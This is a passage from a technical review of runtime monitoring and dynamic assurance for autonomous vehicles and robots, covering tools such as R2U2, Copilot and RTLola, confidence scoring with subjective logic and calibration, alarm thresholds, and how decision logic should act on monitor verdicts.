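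Wrong values are harder to detect, but a monitor can compare a reading with earlier ones. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018), in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, did this for the uncrewed aircraft of the German Aerospace Center. Their monitor calculates the distance between consecutive GPS positions and subtracts the distance the aircraft should have covered at its measured velocity. It reports a jump if:

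d_GPS − v·Δt > 1 m

An aircraft flying at 10 m/s moves 0.2 metres between samples if its position is sampled 50 times per second. If its GPS position jumps by 5 metres between samples, the check fails, even though each position is plausible on its own. A slow drift can still pass, because an error that grows by half a metre per sample never exceeds the limit but reaches 250 metres after ten seconds.

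A monitor can also compare different sensors. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, present a monitoring tool that NASA later used on the Troupe rovers. They distinguish checks on single values from rules about how values relate. One of their rules for an uncrewed aircraft is:

□( □[0,5 s] (V_z > 0) → ◇[0,2 s] (Δalt > θ) )

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some point". Brackets, where present, give the time interval that the symbol covers. V_z is the vertical speed, Δalt is the change in barometric altitude and θ is a threshold. The rule requires that once the vertical speed has been positive for five seconds, the altimeter shows a climb within the next two seconds. A frozen altimeter would break this rule but pass any range check.

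Such rules can find real faults. NASA grounded its Swift uncrewed aircraft for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause of disrupted data transmissions. A configuration mismatch had made buffers overflow, which corrupted a growing number of magnetometer packets. Rozier and Schumann report that their tool diagnosed the problem in real time when the team replayed the flight data. The rules counted bad packets and checked that the magnetometer registered movement whenever the aircraft was turning. This is weaker evidence than a diagnosis in flight, because the team developed the rules with this incident as its main example.

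The underwater vehicle's six numbers would allow a similar rule, though *ACCESS* does not include one. The numbers include the obstacle's velocity, so a monitor that also had the vehicle's own velocity could predict how much the distance should change between readings and flag a sudden jump from 3 metres to 30.

### The Last Response Engine and the service

In addition to receiving advice, the underwater vehicle routes every command to its autopilot through the Last Response Engine. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, call the engine the vehicle's core safety component, which monitors behaviour and enforces safety constraints. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes collision-avoidance transitions in the engine that override the operator's commands.

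The engine responds to obstacles, while the service checks whether the reasons for trusting the engine still hold. Even if the rest of the vehicle used none of the service's verdicts, the engine would slow the vehicle near a static obstacle, provided its sensors worked.

The engine's published model accepts only the operator's requests and a signal that a task has ended, so it has no input for a verdict. The operator could consult the service and then request high caution mode, but Wei and colleagues do not model that step.

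### What the *ACCESS* evaluation measured

Wei and colleagues posed four research questions: whether the method saves engineers time, whether it works in different fields, how many kinds of engineering model the tool can handle, and how well it handles large models. None concerns whether a system adapts in time after a verdict.

For the first question, three engineers each worked on two subsystems under one condition. The subsystems were the underwater vehicle's power supply and the navigation unit of a search-and-rescue robot. The last two of the method's seven steps make the case dynamic and evaluate it during operation. The engineer who wrote text documents could not carry out those steps, because software cannot evaluate a text document against live data. The headline times of 505, 262 and 87 minutes for the power supply therefore cover different amounts of work:

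| Condition | Power supply, total | Steps 1 to 5 | Steps 6 and 7 | Navigation unit, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text documents | 505 min | 505 min | not possible | 1,143 min (steps 1 to 5) |
| General modelling tools | 262 min | 185 min | 77 min | 502 min |
| ACME | 87 min | 83 min | 4 min | 105 min |

On the steps that all three engineers completed, the tools' advantage is larger than the totals suggest. However, only one engineer worked in each condition, so part of the difference could come from the engineers' own speed, even though Wei and colleagues describe them as having roughly the same expertise. The gap between text documents and ACME is large enough that the tool probably helped, but the size of its effect is unclear.

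The 77 and 4 minutes spent on the last two steps are the most relevant figures for a runtime service, and they suggest that a team with a suitable tool can add runtime checks quickly. The experiment recorded only the time and the number of elements in each case, so it doesn't show whether the engineers chose useful rules. Writing a correct rule can be difficult. One of the published design-time rules is supposed to check three transitions called t4, t5 and t6, but its code retrieves t4, t6 and t7.

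To test the tool on large models, the team measured how long an evaluation took:

| Model elements | Evaluation time | Time per element |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | 0.1 s | 0.9 ms |
| 269 | 0.2 s | 0.7 ms |
| 1,369 | 0.8 s | 0.6 ms |
| 5,689 | 4.1 s | 0.7 ms |
| 5,689,000 | 48.3 s | 0.008 ms |

The largest set of models from the team's actual systems had 5,689 elements. The researchers made the larger sets by duplicating models, and ACME ran out of memory on one with about 569 million elements. The last row of the table is hard to explain, because 5,689,000 elements would take over an hour at the speed of the smaller sets. Wei and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

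At these speeds, the service cannot evaluate the whole case within a 50-millisecond period. Even the smallest set took twice that long, and the set with 5,689 elements took 82 periods. At about 0.7 milliseconds per element, the service could process around 70 elements in one period. That should be enough for one rule and one obstacle reading, so the period is plausible if the service re-runs only the dynamic parts. Most of the case does not need to run again. For example, a proof about the engine's state machine cannot change during a dive.

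Wei and colleagues are inconsistent about which parts of the assurance case the service evaluates. They first say it evaluates the dynamic parts, but in their case study it executes all the validation rules. They also report no timing for the 50-millisecond loop itself. Engineers would need to know the longest time an evaluation can take on the vehicle's own computer, not just the average, because a late verdict adds to the distance the vehicle travels before it starts to stop.

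Wei and colleagues write that they deployed both systems in a realistic environment, but according to the case study, the vehicle was not yet fit for operational trials and its runtime data came from simulation. The case study therefore shows that the software can mark a claim invalid when a number is out of range, but not how often real sensors would trigger the rule or how many real faults it would catch.

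### NASA's Troupe rovers

Troupe is a project at NASA's Ames Research Center to develop a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. Each rover runs applications that exchange messages over a software bus, a shared channel where any application can publish data and any other can subscribe to it. An application called LOCIO publishes the rover's position, which the navigation and mapping applications use.

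*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, starts from the hazard, identified in the rovers' assurance case, that a wrong position estimate could make a rover collide with an obstacle or get stuck. The position sensor is noisy, so software smooths its output with a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction. Large errors in the measurements can make the filter's estimates inaccurate. The case therefore includes safeguards that discard impossible positions and flag suspicious changes, and the team initially estimated that these would catch 99% of large errors.

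Monitors can count how often the safeguards detect an error, and the team uses these counts as measures of assurance. A rising count could indicate a failing sensor. The count alone cannot confirm the 99% estimate, because it leaves out errors the safeguards missed.

The team wrote its requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English. A sentence can specify when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, what must happen and by when. One requirement is that whenever the quality of LOCIO's position estimate is "critical", it must recover to "low" within one second. FRET translates this into temporal logic:

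□( critical → ◇[0,1 s] low )

A precise requirement can still be wrong. The scale also has a level called "good". If "low" means only the low level, a rover whose position quality went straight from critical to good would violate the requirement, even though good is better than low. FRET has a simulator for finding such mistakes. An engineer edits an example of how the signals change over time, and the display turns green if the example satisfies the requirement and red if it doesn't.

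### Copilot and R2U2

Troupe uses two tools to turn requirements into monitors. The first is Copilot, a language for writing monitors that NASA also uses on drones. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperature samples and calls one function if the average is below 18 °C and another if it is above 21 °C. The generated C code keeps the five samples in a fixed array and overwrites the oldest at each step. Copilot rejects any monitor that would need future values or an unlimited history, so every monitor runs in a fixed amount of memory.

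The surrounding application, not Copilot, supplies the functions that the monitor calls. These functions determine whether the design is non-invasive, so the same monitor could work in an invasive or a non-invasive design. In a thermostat, they would turn the heating on or off. On the rovers, a tool called Ogma wraps the monitor in an application that publishes the monitor's results on the bus.

Scott and colleagues also built a verifier for the generated C code. For each monitor, it proves that the code calls the same functions with the same arguments as the Copilot description would, at every step and for every input. Their tests exposed several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, where Copilot's definition gives 0. The proof covers only the translation from Copilot to C, so it would not reveal that an engineer had specified the wrong property.

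R2U2 is the tool that checks the altimeter and magnetometer rules described above. It filters the incoming data, converts them into true-or-false statements and evaluates temporal formulas over those statements. At each step it reports a formula as true, false, or "maybe" if the verdict is still inconclusive. These regular updates also let other software check that the monitor is still running.

On the rovers, the Copilot application evaluates its monitors whenever new data arrive, while R2U2 runs once per second. A one-second interval is slow for the position quality requirement, which has a one-second deadline. If R2U2 uses only the latest value each time it runs, it will miss any drop in quality that begins and ends between two runs. It could also detect a violation up to a second late.

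Both applications publish their results on the bus, and a telemetry application sends them to the ground, where control software displays them. The rover's decision maker can also use R2U2's results for contingency planning. This is close to the non-invasive pattern, but unlike in *ACCESS*, the messages concern individual requirements and no software uses them to update the assurance case. Sljivo and colleagues leave this step to future work, so for now a person on the ground would have to work out which claims a violation undermines.

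The team tested the monitors on one rover. It stood on a table for a minute, then people moved it around the table, away from it and back. The Copilot monitor reported invalid positions when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. R2U2 reported a critical drop in quality only during startup, although quality sometimes fell below 70% while the rover was moving. The team also compared the raw sensor signal with a one-second average, which suppressed short false alarms but suffered from signal dropouts.

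This is stronger evidence than the *ACCESS* simulation in that the data came from real hardware. But the rover was not carrying out a mission, and the experiment did not test whether its decision maker could use the results. Neither project has therefore shown a vehicle changing its behaviour in response to a verdict.

### When observation is unobtrusive

A service without authority over a system can still disturb it. One "U" in R2U2 stands for "unobtrusive", which Rozier and Schumann define strictly. The monitor must not change the system's behavior, upset its timing, use up its allowance of weight, power or bandwidth, or endanger the system's certification.

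How R2U2 can use the bus depends on the system. The Swift aircraft already had flight certification, so R2U2 could only read from its bus. On another NASA platform, R2U2 could also publish messages without breaking the requirements. A strictly read-only monitor is the least obtrusive kind, but it cannot deliver a verdict to the decision logic over the bus it reads. An advisory service therefore needs at least one output, and engineers have to show that its messages cannot delay or displace others.

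On the rovers, R2U2 is a separate application that requires no changes to the rest of the software. Even if it never sends a command, a monitor that shares a processor with another application uses time that application might need. Sljivo and colleagues' conclusion that monitoring does not affect the system's behaviour is therefore too strong. They describe R2U2's additional burden as minimal at one run per second and suggest that a co-processor could reduce it further.

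Adolf and colleagues measured this effect during a simulated flight on a test rig, with the monitors running on the same flight computer as the control software. The navigation, control and mission software each ran 50 times per second. When the monitors processed each input as it arrived, the average rates did not change. When the monitors stored 100 inputs and processed them in a burst, the averages shifted slightly, to between 50.1 and 50.3 per second. However, individual delays may not show up in an average, because a controller that runs one cycle late and the next one early has the same average rate as one that is always on time.

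Separate hardware removes this problem. Casimiro and colleagues describe an observer on a reconfigurable chip that plugs into the computer's bus and records the activity there. To time a function, the observer watches for the addresses of the function's first and last instructions. It adds no code to the software and takes no processor time from it. R2U2 also has a hardware version. Rozier and Schumann describe this version as having no overhead and the software version as having low overhead.

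Aircraft developers have used similar methods. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes work with Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric aircraft, on monitors written in a language called RTLola. The RTLola compiler can produce hardware monitors that are formally guaranteed not to interfere with the aircraft's normal operation. For a test flight of a cargo drone, the team instead put one monitor in the ground station. A monitor there uses none of the aircraft's computing power, but it depends on the data link and would need that link to send any advice back to the aircraft.

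By these standards, the obtrusiveness of the *ACCESS* service is unknown. Each call to the Runtime Data Driver takes some time, but Wei and colleagues do not report how much processor time or memory the service uses.

A monitor can check only the data that reach it. R2U2 can monitor closed-source software without modifying it, but only if that software publishes some record that R2U2 can read. A slow connection can also limit what R2U2 monitors, as the bandwidth of a serial link did in earlier projects. The aircraft that Adolf and colleagues worked on had no software bus, so they connected their monitor to the existing logging interface.

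The service can read only the data that the vehicle publishes, so not every claim can become dynamic. If a claim depends on a quantity that the vehicle never publishes, engineers have to argue for the claim by other means, infer the quantity from published data, or change the software to publish it. Changing the software gives up the advantage of leaving a certified component alone.

A missing message can still be informative. In the Airbus A340 incident, a monitor on the data bus could have detected that the fuel computer's commands had stopped, even though it could not have read the computer's internal state.

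Neither separate hardware nor a faster service helps if the monitor and the vehicle depend on the same faulty sensor measurement. In the earlier example, the Last Response Engine and the service both received a distance of 30 metres, and both produced the wrong result.

An independent sensor makes the error detectable, but a disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. Rozier and Schumann faced this problem on an aircraft with a laser altimeter and a barometric one. They added a third source, the vertical speed from the inertial navigation unit, and accounted for the laser altimeter being less reliable to begin with. Using data from a flight in which the laser altimeter failed, R2U2 combined these sources to estimate the probability that each altimeter was healthy.

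## Verdicts that express a degree of confidence

R2U2 estimates the probability that each altimeter is healthy, which gives the aircraft's software more information than a pass or a fail would. A valid-or-invalid verdict suits a rule with a clear limit, like the range checks in *ACCESS*, but is less suited to uncertain evidence. For example, a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images is usually slightly wrong and occasionally very wrong. If the service could publish only "valid" or "invalid", the decision logic could not distinguish slight doubt from near-certain failure. With a graded verdict, it could slow the aircraft down in the first case and stop it in the second.

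A graded verdict still has to refer to a stated claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for assurance cases that expose the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, instead of presenting safety as a single binary property. A single confidence figure for a whole vehicle, like a single "invalid" verdict on a whole assurance case, would be little help in locating a problem.

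### The taxiing aircraft

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) is an early example. It studies an uncrewed aircraft that taxis autonomously. A camera on the wing films the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The claim to be assured is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. In the paper, an "assurance measure" is the probability that such a claim holds.

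The true distance is unknown during taxiing, so the team estimates it with a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a model that links uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities and repeats the links at every time step. It divides the runway's width into nine strips, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline and two outside. Each update combines three sources:

- The current camera image. A set of 280 decision trees, which the team trained separately from the perception network, assigns a probability to each strip. If a detector flags the image as unlike the training data, the image counts for less.
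- The previous estimate of the aircraft's position, since an aircraft cannot jump sideways.
- The perception network's previous outputs, since they determined how the controller steered.

The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven inner strips. In one test scenario it was about 95%. The model can also predict ahead without new images, in six steps of 0.33 seconds, or about two seconds in total. The team based this period on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

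The service withdraws the claim when:

Pr(distance from centreline ≥ 2 m) ≥ 0.3

The team set this threshold using the engineering judgement of its industrial partners, who wanted to avoid both running off the runway and stopping too often.

The threshold may fail when the model is most uncertain. Asaadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model spreads its probability evenly when its inputs differ from the data used to build it. But an even spread over nine strips gives the two outer strips a combined probability of 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold. The claim would then not be rejected, even though the model's output gave no indication of where the aircraft was.

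### How many violations the model caught

The team compared the Bayesian network with the perception network's own estimate, counting an estimate of 2 metres or more from the centreline as a violation. They ran the tests in a flight simulator, with the aircraft taxiing at constant speed in conditions the developers had not used to build either network.

The study reports sensitivity and specificity, but it reverses the usual convention for alarms. "Positive" means that the property holds. Sensitivity is therefore the share of safe positions that the model accepts as safe, and specificity is the share of real violations that it catches. The table converts these figures into violations caught and false alarms, where a false alarm is a safe position that the model flags:

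| Perception network's training conditions | Test | Violations caught, perception network | Violations caught, Bayesian network | False alarms, perception network | False alarms, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
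| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

In the midday overcast test, the perception network almost always estimated that the aircraft was within the limit, even when it was outside. A monitor that checked only the perception network's output would have missed nearly every violation. The Bayesian network caught 99% of them because it assessed the image separately.

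The clear late-morning test is less reassuring. The perception network missed four violations in five, even though the conditions resembled those it was trained on, and the Bayesian network missed one in five. The two networks are also not fully independent, since both use the same camera. The perception network had not learned from overcast images, and Asaadi and colleagues do not make clear whether the Bayesian network in the overcast test had. If it had, some of its advantage came from broader data, and a developer could have gained part of that advantage by retraining the perception network.

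### Whether "stop" is still advice

The team converted the assurance measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop, using thresholds and a simple model of how likely the aircraft was to run off the side of the runway.

Whether a command to stop is a takeover depends on what has the authority to refuse it. Asaadi and colleagues intend the measure for a component such as a contingency management system, which chooses the aircraft's response to problems. If that component belongs to the decision logic and may keep the aircraft moving, for instance because another aircraft is landing behind it, the command is advice. If the command goes straight to the brakes and nothing can refuse it, the service has authority over the aircraft. This design is closer to simplex, with braking as the baseline controller.

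The study leaves the contingency management system to a separate article, so its results concern the quality of the verdicts, not how the aircraft behaved after receiving them.

### Updating confidence by counting

The taxiing model estimates what will happen in the next two seconds. Confidence can also change slowly, as evidence accumulates over many missions. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, return to the taxiing aircraft with an illustrative example. A safeguard is supposed to disconnect the perception network when it becomes unreliable, and it works in 24 of 32 flight tests. The estimated probability that it works is 24/32, or 0.75. In operation it then works in only 6 of 10 cases, so the new estimate is:

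(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.71

Denney and Pai feed this figure into a risk model, together with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The official risk category stays at "low", so a service that published only the category would report no change.

A single probability has a different weakness. It can be 0.5 because half of a thousand trials failed, or because nobody has run any. The nine-strip model has this problem too, since it represents ignorance as a moderate probability of being safe.

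### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic separates ignorance from evidence against a claim. It describes confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s contradict it, they are:

- belief: b = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief: d = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty: u = W / (r + s + W)

W determines how quickly uncertainty falls, and is usually 2. With no observations, belief and disbelief are zero and uncertainty is 1.

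*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* applies its method to a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956 in the claim that the network performs well enough, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

During operation, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The update first adds the new observations to the old ones, as Denney and Pai do, and then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames.

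Suppose that two of the ten frames are violations. For this window, belief is 8/12, disbelief is 2/12 and uncertainty is 2/12. If the share of belief that moves is equal to the window's disbelief, the update works as follows:

| Step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| After adding the ten frames | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| After moving 2/12 of belief to disbelief | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

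With simple counting, the two bad frames would hardly change the belief, because more than 2,400 earlier observations outweigh them. The penalty makes their effect immediate, but by the same arithmetic, belief would need about 7,600 frames without a violation to return to 0.95. Recovery would be faster with the published method, which adds uncertainty to the starting figures to allow for doubts about the test data.

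The team tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly in a scene with violations, and it rose in a scene without them. Some uncertainty remained in a short night-time scene because there were few observations. The simulator supplied the true positions of the cones, which a car on a real road would not have, so the monitor would need another way to detect what the network had missed, such as a second sensor.

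### The Continuous Assurance Framework

A service with a confidence score needs a rule for when a claim stops counting as supported. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes one in its Continuous Assurance Framework, in which engineers attach two types of monitor to goals in an assurance case.

An assumption monitor checks a design-time assumption about sensor data or the control loop. If the assumption fails, the monitor reopens the goal and attaches a record of what happened. A confidence monitor tracks a numerical score for a goal and reopens it for review if the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. Assumption monitors mainly address random disturbances such as noise and gaps in the data, while confidence monitors address risks that nobody recognised before operation.

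The framework does not specify how to compute the score. Subjective logic could supply it, but the threshold would need to be chosen carefully, because the cone detector's belief starts at 0.956, and a single bad frame in a window of ten would lower it to 0.876 and reopen the goal.

The team has built only the design-time part, for an example robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility. They verified models of the robot's control software, generated part of an assurance case from the results and added the monitor annotations by hand. The runtime monitors are future work, so the framework provides no evidence yet about how well either type performs.

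### Calibration

The decision logic can treat a confidence of 0.9 as a probability only if the claim is true in about 90% of the cases where the service publishes 0.9. A service with this property is well calibrated.

The subjective-logic method responds quickly, but its belief values are not calibrated. If the cone detector produces one bad frame in every hundred, the update rule above reduces belief from 0.956 to about 0.48 after 1,000 frames, although 99% of the frames were good. Each violation removes a twelfth of the belief, and the clean frames in between restore less than that. The result is useful as an alarm level but unsuitable for calculations that need a probability.

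Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, measure calibration directly. Their monitors estimate whether the assumptions behind a safety proof hold, which is the task that Rushby set for runtime certification. They treat overconfidence as worse than excessive doubt, since it leads to missed alarms, and define a conservative calibration error:

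CCE = max over p of [ p − Pr(A | M = p) ]

M is the confidence the monitor publishes, and A is the event that the assumption holds. If the assumption holds in only 70% of the cases where the monitor publishes 0.9, the error is at least 0.2. If the error is zero or negative, the monitor is never overconfident.

The team adjusts each monitor's output using a separate set of data, and can penalise overconfidence more heavily in this step. It then combines the monitors, for example by multiplying their confidences. In a test with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, the product of two monitors had an average calibration error of 0.11 and a conservative error of 0.18. Squaring the product reduced the conservative error to −0.04 but raised the average error to 0.24. The service would no longer be overconfident, but its confidence would often be too low.

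Good average calibration can also hide poor calibration in particular conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) shows this with an object detector and a large set of road images. Overall, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a detection rate of 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 and missed 17, for which subjective logic gives a belief of 0.21, a disbelief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.08. A service that reported the overall 65% in these conditions would be badly overconfident.

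Herd and colleagues therefore keep separate counts for each combination of weather and light. If the vehicle assigns a probability of 80% to one combination and 20% to another, it divides each new observation between their counts in that proportion. This requires reliable information about the weather. When the team wrongly assigned clear-day observations to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. A few errors were enough to cause this because there were so few genuine observations of fog. The method also never discounts old evidence, so a detector that has recently deteriorated could keep a good score for a long time.

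### Correlated evidence

All these counting methods assume that each observation adds new information, but consecutive camera frames often don't. If a lorry hides a row of cones for ten frames, the detector's ten failures have one cause. Ten clean frames of an easy scene are similarly repetitive. Counting those clean frames separately gives a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while counting them as one observation gives 0.33 and 0.67. The subjective-logic method treats its ten-frame windows as independent, and correlation between them is left to future work.

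Correlation also matters when a service combines several monitors. Ruchkin and colleagues treat failures of different assumptions as independent, and warn that this may not be conservative if the failures share a cause. For example, if two sensors each work with probability 0.9 and fail independently, a claim that needs at least one of them holds with probability 0.99. If they always fail together, perhaps because they share a power supply, the probability is only 0.9, and the risk of losing both is ten times what a service that assumes independence would report. If the claim needs both sensors, the same service would report a probability that is too low, 0.81 instead of 0.9.

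### Missed hazards and needless stops

Even a perfectly calibrated service needs a threshold, and the right one depends on the cost of each type of error. Let M be the cost of missing a violation and S the cost of a needless stop. If stopping prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability p of a violation satisfies:

p × M > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + M)

The taxiing study's threshold of 0.3 is therefore appropriate if missing a violation is about 2.3 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. That ratio could be reasonable, because an aircraft 2 metres from the centreline is still on the runway. If a miss were 19 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.05. Asaadi and colleagues did not derive their threshold this way, and they leave more principled decision methods to future work.

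The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often violations occur. In the midday overcast test, the Bayesian network caught 99% of violations and flagged 20% of safe positions. If 1% of positions were violations, 10,000 positions would produce 99 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. About 95% of the alarms would then be false, which would be a good reason for the decision logic to discount them.

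*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for this trade-off. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to needless rejections. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied them to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images. One checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended approach, another compares properties such as brightness with the training images, and the last looks for unusual activity inside the neural network. The figures are shares of all images:

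| Monitors | Wrong results rejected (safety gain) | Wrong results accepted (residual hazard) | Correct results rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the wrong results, but also 39% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that this leaves too little availability for a safety-critical system. A low residual hazard can be misleading on its own. When the researchers added light noise to the images, the image-property monitor let no wrong result through because it rejected 99.8% of all images.

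These figures treat each image separately, whereas a landing produces a long sequence of images. An aircraft might manage if a few are rejected and the next ones are good, but a long run of rejections could force it to abandon the landing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends judging a monitor within the whole system. Engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions. For an advisory service, the test would have to include the decision logic, since the consequences of a false alarm depend on how that logic responds.

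## How the decision logic acts on the advice

Once the decision logic has a verdict, it must choose a response. Engineers often organise this kind of software around the MAPE-K loop, which *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software* (Baxter, van Acker and colleagues) traces to IBM. The loop's four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) share a store of knowledge, the K in the name.

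### From verdict to response

Suppose the underwater vehicle from *ACCESS* is crossing its pond when the service reports that the obstacle readings are no longer trustworthy. The loop then runs as follows:

1. In the monitor step, the decision logic reads the verdict, together with the vehicle's speed, depth and battery charge.
2. In the analyse step, it works out whether the verdict matters at the moment. A faulty obstacle sensor matters in the middle of a crossing, but much less when the vehicle is already stationary.
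3. In the plan step, it picks a response and puts the necessary actions in order.
4. In the execute step, it sends the new goal or settings to the controller.

The shared knowledge includes the mission, the available configurations and recent verdicts. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) also includes the outcomes of previous actions in this knowledge. If changing the sensor didn't help last time, the plan step can try something else.

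The mildest response is usually to slow down. In an example from Alberts (2025), a robot in an unsafe position lowers the maximum speed its navigation software may use. The decision logic could also switch to another sensor, drop part of the mission (such as the stretch along the pond's wall) or retreat to a safe state. The right choice depends on which claim failed. Slowing down helps if a sensor has become noisy, because the vehicle has time to collect more readings, but it helps much less if the sensor is dead.

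The decision logic also needs feedback on whether its response worked. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) distinguishes monitoring the system from monitoring its adaptations. If the response was to replace a sensor, a service that checks only the original sensor would not reveal that the replacement had failed to start.

### What the message should contain

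A bare "valid" or "invalid" is not enough for these steps. A more useful message would have the following fields, shown here with invented values:

| Field | Example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Obstacle readings are within range" | The vehicle halts over a claim that its current task does not depend on |
| Result | Valid, invalid or unknown | Missing evidence counts as good evidence |
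| Time of the data | 14:03:07.250 | The service re-checks an old reading and presents it as current |
| Expiry time | 14:03:07.450 | The decision logic acts on a verdict after conditions have changed |
| Message number | 48,211 | Nobody notices that the service has stopped |

The message number serves as a heartbeat, a signal that keeps arriving as long as the sender is running, but it doesn't show that the data are fresh. If a sensor failed and its last good reading kept passing the range check, as could happen in *ACCESS*, each new verdict could be based on a reading that was minutes old. The expiry time should therefore count from when the reading was taken, not from when it was checked.

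The *ACCESS* service runs every 50 milliseconds. If each verdict expired 200 milliseconds after its reading, the decision logic could miss two messages in a row and still have a current verdict. A longer expiry time would allow for more missed messages, but the vehicle would travel further on outdated advice. The service and the decision logic also need a common clock.

The decision logic should treat an expired verdict as "unknown". The service should publish "unknown" itself when it has no data, as with the default zeros in *ACCESS* before the first reading, or when the data are ambiguous. For example, Baxter and colleagues' software for the TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, had difficulty distinguishing a blocked view from objects that were out of range because of the way the scanner's driver reported its data. "Unknown" means there is no current evidence either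 way, so it may justify slowing down where "invalid" would justify a halt.

A crashed service cannot report its own crash, so designers have to program the decision logic to respond when the service's messages stop. The best default response depends on what else protects the vehicle. The underwater vehicle's Last Response Engine would still slow it near obstacles, so halting after every lost connection seems excessive. A vehicle that relies on a neural network with no other check should probably stop. The loop can also fail. *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the software that implements the loop among the sources of uncertainty in a robot. If the decision logic freezes, it cannot read the service's messages, and only a lower layer can help, such as a controller that stops the vehicle when it no longer receives new goals.

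### A published message

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project on self-adaptive robots, has produced a message with some of these fields. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, trained a neural network to forecast a robot's motion and then reconstruct its own forecast. A poor reconstruction suggests that the robot is heading for a situation unlike the training data. The network also repeats each forecast with random parts of itself switched off, and a wide spread between the results indicates uncertainty. Each of the two measures has its own threshold:

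τ = μ + kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the measure on normal data, and k sets the sensitivity, for example 3.

The two thresholds give four possible results: normal or abnormal, and in each case confident or uncertain. Isaku and colleagues suggest that a confident abnormal result could trigger adaptation immediately, while an uncertain one could lead to further monitoring or human review. In a simulated ferry example, the message covers time steps 420 to 479 and classifies the forecast as abnormal with confidence. It also lists the three quantities with the largest errors: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. This helps the plan step more than a bare alarm would, but the message has no expiry time and doesn't refer to any claim in an assurance case.

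The detector separated normal from disturbed motion well. The probability that it ranked a random abnormal case above a random normal one was up to 98% for the ferry and 96% for an office robot. For the office robot, however, 48.75% of results were confidently normal, 51.25% were confidently abnormal, and none were uncertain. Isaku and colleagues consider this a sign of possible overconfidence. It also means that a robot following the suggested rule, which is to ask for human review only when a result is uncertain, would never ask.

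### Preventing oscillation

A verdict that keeps changing can make the vehicle switch repeatedly between modes. Baxter and colleagues saw a version of this on the TurtleBot. Their software detects when something blocks part of the scanner's view and makes the robot rotate as it drives so that it can see the hidden area. On the physical robot, noisy data looked like brief blockages and caused unnecessary spinning, which had not happened in simulation.

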